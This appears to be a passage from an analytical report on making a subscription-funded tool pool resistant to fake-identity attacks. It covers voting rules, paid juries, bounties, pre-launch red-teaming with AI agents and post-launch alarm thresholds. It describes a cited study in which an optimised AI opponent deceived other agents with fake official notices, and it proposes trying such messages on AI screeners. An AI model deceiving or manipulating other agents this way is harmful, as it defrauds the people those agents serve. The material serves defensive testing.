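Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, simulated a used-car market in which one dishonest owner controlled up to nine of the 12 sellers. They programmed the owner to replace any of its sellers whose rating fell below 0.3 with a new one rated 0.8. With nine sellers, the owner took only 10 to 17 percent of revenue, because buyers avoided many suspicious offers. But buyers made about 40 percent fewer bids than when the owner had three sellers, so the owner's revenue understates the damage. A pool that uses ratings should start new accounts with no rating rather than a good one.

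### Charges, waiting periods and juries

If the operator charged each voter $7.42 a month, the owner of the 200 identities would only break even over a year. But honest voters earn nothing by voting, so many of them would stop. If only 1,000 remained, the owner would direct $3,333 a month, and the charge would have to rise to $15 to prevent a profit.

Limiting the vote to current subscribers costs honest subscribers nothing extra, but it costs the owner only $3 a month per identity, because $7 of each fee comes back through use. A fake subscription loses money by itself, but its vote makes it worth buying. The owner would net $1,218 a month and recover the outlay in the fourth month.

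A face check before each vote would force the owner to get the sellers' help every month. If the sellers charged $20 per identity each time, the owner would lose $2,182 a month. If they rented out their identities for $5, which seems plausible given what happened at Idena, the owner would still make $818.

A three-month waiting period before an account can vote only postpones the profit when used alone, but it works well with detection. Suppose a monthly check catches 20 percent of the remaining fakes. Without a wait, the fakes' owner makes about $3,116 in the first year. With the wait, the fakes go through four checks before the first payout, only about 82 survive, and the owner loses about $543.

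The operator could also draw a new jury of 100 each month from everyone with a verified account. If all of them were willing to serve, the owner would hold about 2 percent of the seats and direct $392 a month. If only the 2,000 usual voters and the fakes agreed, the owner would be back to $1,818. If a $40 payment persuaded half of the honest people to serve, the owner's share would be 3.8 percent, or $769 a month, including the payments to fake jurors, which come out of the $20,000.

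| Who decides the vote | Owner's monthly income | Monthly cost | Outlay recovered | Profit after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a verified account | $1,818 | $0 | Month 3 | $17,818 |
| Current subscribers | $1,818 | $600 | Month 4 | $10,618 |
| Accounts at least three months old | $1,818 from month 4 | $0 | Month 6 | $12,364 |
| A paid jury | $769 | $0 | Month 6 | $5,231 |
| A paid jury of subscribers of at least three months | $769 from month 4 | $600 | Month 38 | −$4,277 |

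The last row is the best choice here because it makes the attack unprofitable for more than three years, even if the operator never catches a fake. However, it depends on honest subscribers agreeing to serve. If only a fifth do, the owner makes $5,164 in the first year.

Assigning tools to jurors at random would help further, unless an owner used the same fake identities to nominate tools and to judge them. Suppose each owner can nominate one tool a month, and each juror spends two hours reviewing 12 of the 400 nominated tools. A fake juror would have only about a 3 percent chance of being assigned a particular tool. But if the owner also used the same 200 identities to nominate 200 tools written by agents, more than 99 percent of the fake jurors would be assigned at least one of them.

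### Four and a half thousand good tools

Now suppose 200 new owners and some existing ones add 4,500 working tools with help from AI agents. The pool then has 5,000 tools from 600 real owners, and nobody has cheated.

If 40 percent of a typical subscriber's use goes to the new tools, the original 500 tools earn $42,000 instead of $70,000, and their average monthly income falls from $140 to $84. The user-centric rule can't prevent this, and arguably shouldn't, because subscribers chose the new tools. Keeping the original tools' average income at $140 would take about 6,700 more subscribers.

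The jury can cope because each owner may nominate only one tool. With 600 nominations, each juror needs three hours instead of two to give each tool the same attention. If owners could nominate all their tools, each juror would need 25 hours.

Bounties come under the most strain. Suppose the operator used to receive 100 reports a month. Reviewers spent 15 minutes running each proof and four more hours on each of the 25 that passed, for a total of 125 hours, and found 20 valid flaws. With ten times as many tools, there might be 200 valid flaws a month. Checking those alone would take 850 hours, and rewards would cost $100,000. The operator could offer bounties only for the 500 most-used tools, but flaws in the rest might go unreported.

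### Paying a team to attack the pool

Before launch, the operator should pay a team to use agents to extract as much money as it can from a copy of the pool. A budget of $10,000 is reasonable, since the 200 identities would have made $17,818 in a year under the original voting rule. Two weeks is at the long end for such exercises. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions gave human testers between 30 minutes and two weeks.

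The copy uses play money, simulated subscribers and volunteer jurors. The team can buy extra identities at $20 each, and its score is what it extracts in a simulated year minus what it spends. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source environment for experiments with agent markets, could provide some of the software.

The team's agents should be free to revise their methods after each attempt. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary AI opponent with one whose instructions they repeatedly rewrote, keeping the most profitable versions. In one game, which resembles a small funding pool, two agents decide how much to contribute to a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of them. Against six different models, the ordinary opponent gained between 14.5 and 21 on average, while the improved one gained between 30 and 70. In the worst case,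 the other agent paid the whole 100 for something worth 70 to it.

The improved opponent often sent messages that looked like official notices, including one claiming that a technical problem made it safest for the other agent to pay first. If the pool uses AI to screen tools or bug reports, the team should try similar messages on that AI. Wang and colleagues also turned the worst failures into short rules for the target models, which then did much better against the same opponent. The operator should let the team search again after each fix, since a defence against one trick may not stop another.

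The team needs the full rules, because real attackers will have them. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated a ride-hailing service in Manhattan whose 500 drivers used AI to maximise their income. Drivers declined about 80 percent of requests to move to another area when their agents couldn't read the rules, and 25 percent when they could. Disclosure cut the company's profit by 3.7 percent under one method of choosing where to send drivers, but not under another. The drivers weren't attacking the service, but the results suggest that rules should be tested on agents that have read them.

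The operator should change one rule at a time and repeat the test with several models. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, did this in 33,924 games where three agents had to contribute enough to a common fund. Changing only the rule that decided which agents were eliminated if contributions fell short moved the average share eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The safest rule for one model was not the safest for the other six, so a pool that passes with today's agents needs retesting when new ones appear.

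The operator can also check the vote exhaustively in small cases. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes elections small enough for a program to try every possible ballot. This reveals whether a dishonest ballot would help a voter and whether an AI voter finds it. The paper doesn't yet report results for any model.

An attack team paid only for profit will overlook sabotage, so it should get a separate bonus for attacks that waste reviewers' time or delay payments to honest entrants. The operator can then rerun the most profitable attack 100 times with different simulated users and juries, and launch the pool only if that attack loses money on average.

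### What to watch after launch

The first column of figures below assumes a normal month under the chosen design. The second gives levels at which the operator should investigate.

| Measure | Normal | Investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Tools per owner | 1.25 | Above 2.5 |
| Money a willing juror directs, divided by fees paid | 1.1 | Above 1.2 |
| Share of payouts going to accounts under three months old | 5% | Above 15% |
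| Valid flaws per review hour | 0.16 | Below 0.08 |
| Share of appeals upheld | 10% | Above 33% |

A rise in tools per owner points to an honest flood, but an attack can make the figure look better. If 200 fake owners join with one tool each, it falls from 1.25 to 1.17. The operator should also watch for sudden increases in the number of owners.

The second measure estimates how much an attacker could gain by dividing the money a subscriber directs by the fee they pay. For a $10 fee, a subscriber willing to serve on juries directs $7 through use and an average of $4 through the vote. If the share of people willing to serve falls from half to 40 percent, the vote is worth $5 and the ratio reaches 1.2. A fake identity then gains $2 a month, which repays its price and the fees lost during the waiting period in about 15 months. The operator should recruit more jurors when the ratio is high, though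 a high ratio doesn't mean that any particular subscriber is dishonest.

A cap on total payouts to new accounts limits losses no matter how many identities an owner buys. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a payment system for markets of AI agents that similarly limits the total that honest agents' clients can lose to dishonest providers. The paper also describes how an attacker could use up the limit and block honest payments. This pool should therefore hold payouts above the 15 percent cap until it has checked the accounts, rather than cancel them.

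If valid flaws found per review hour fall by half, the operator should check for a flood of bad reports and consider raising the deposit. If more than a third of appeals succeed, it should stop withholding money automatically until it has improved the detector.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends continuing attack tests after launch and having a way to halt agents' interactions while operators fix a flaw. A reasonable rule for this pool is to pause the vote payment for up to 14 days if suspected fakes may have directed more than 5 percent of it ($1,000). If such suspicions are right half the time, a pause at that threshold saves $500 on average. If a two-week delay costs honest recipients 1 percent of what they are owed, they lose about $190 in total. The savings and losses would be equal at a threshold of about 2 percent, but 5 percent avoids frequent interruptions.

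The pause should not affect the other $80,000. Otherwise, a rival could freeze the whole pool by buying about 263 identities for $5,260, enough to reach the 5 percent threshold. After 14 days, the operator should pay everyone whose share isn't in dispute.

A fixed threshold is also safer than an alarm that only reacts to sudden changes, because an owner who adds ten identities a month would raise the fake share of the jury by less than 0.2 percentage points each time. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) tested its alarms on 100 simulated runs each with a fast attack, a slow attack and no attack. To save money, it replaced the language models with a simple program that behaved similarly. The operator can test its own thresholds this way to find out how often they would interrupt the pool when there is no attack.
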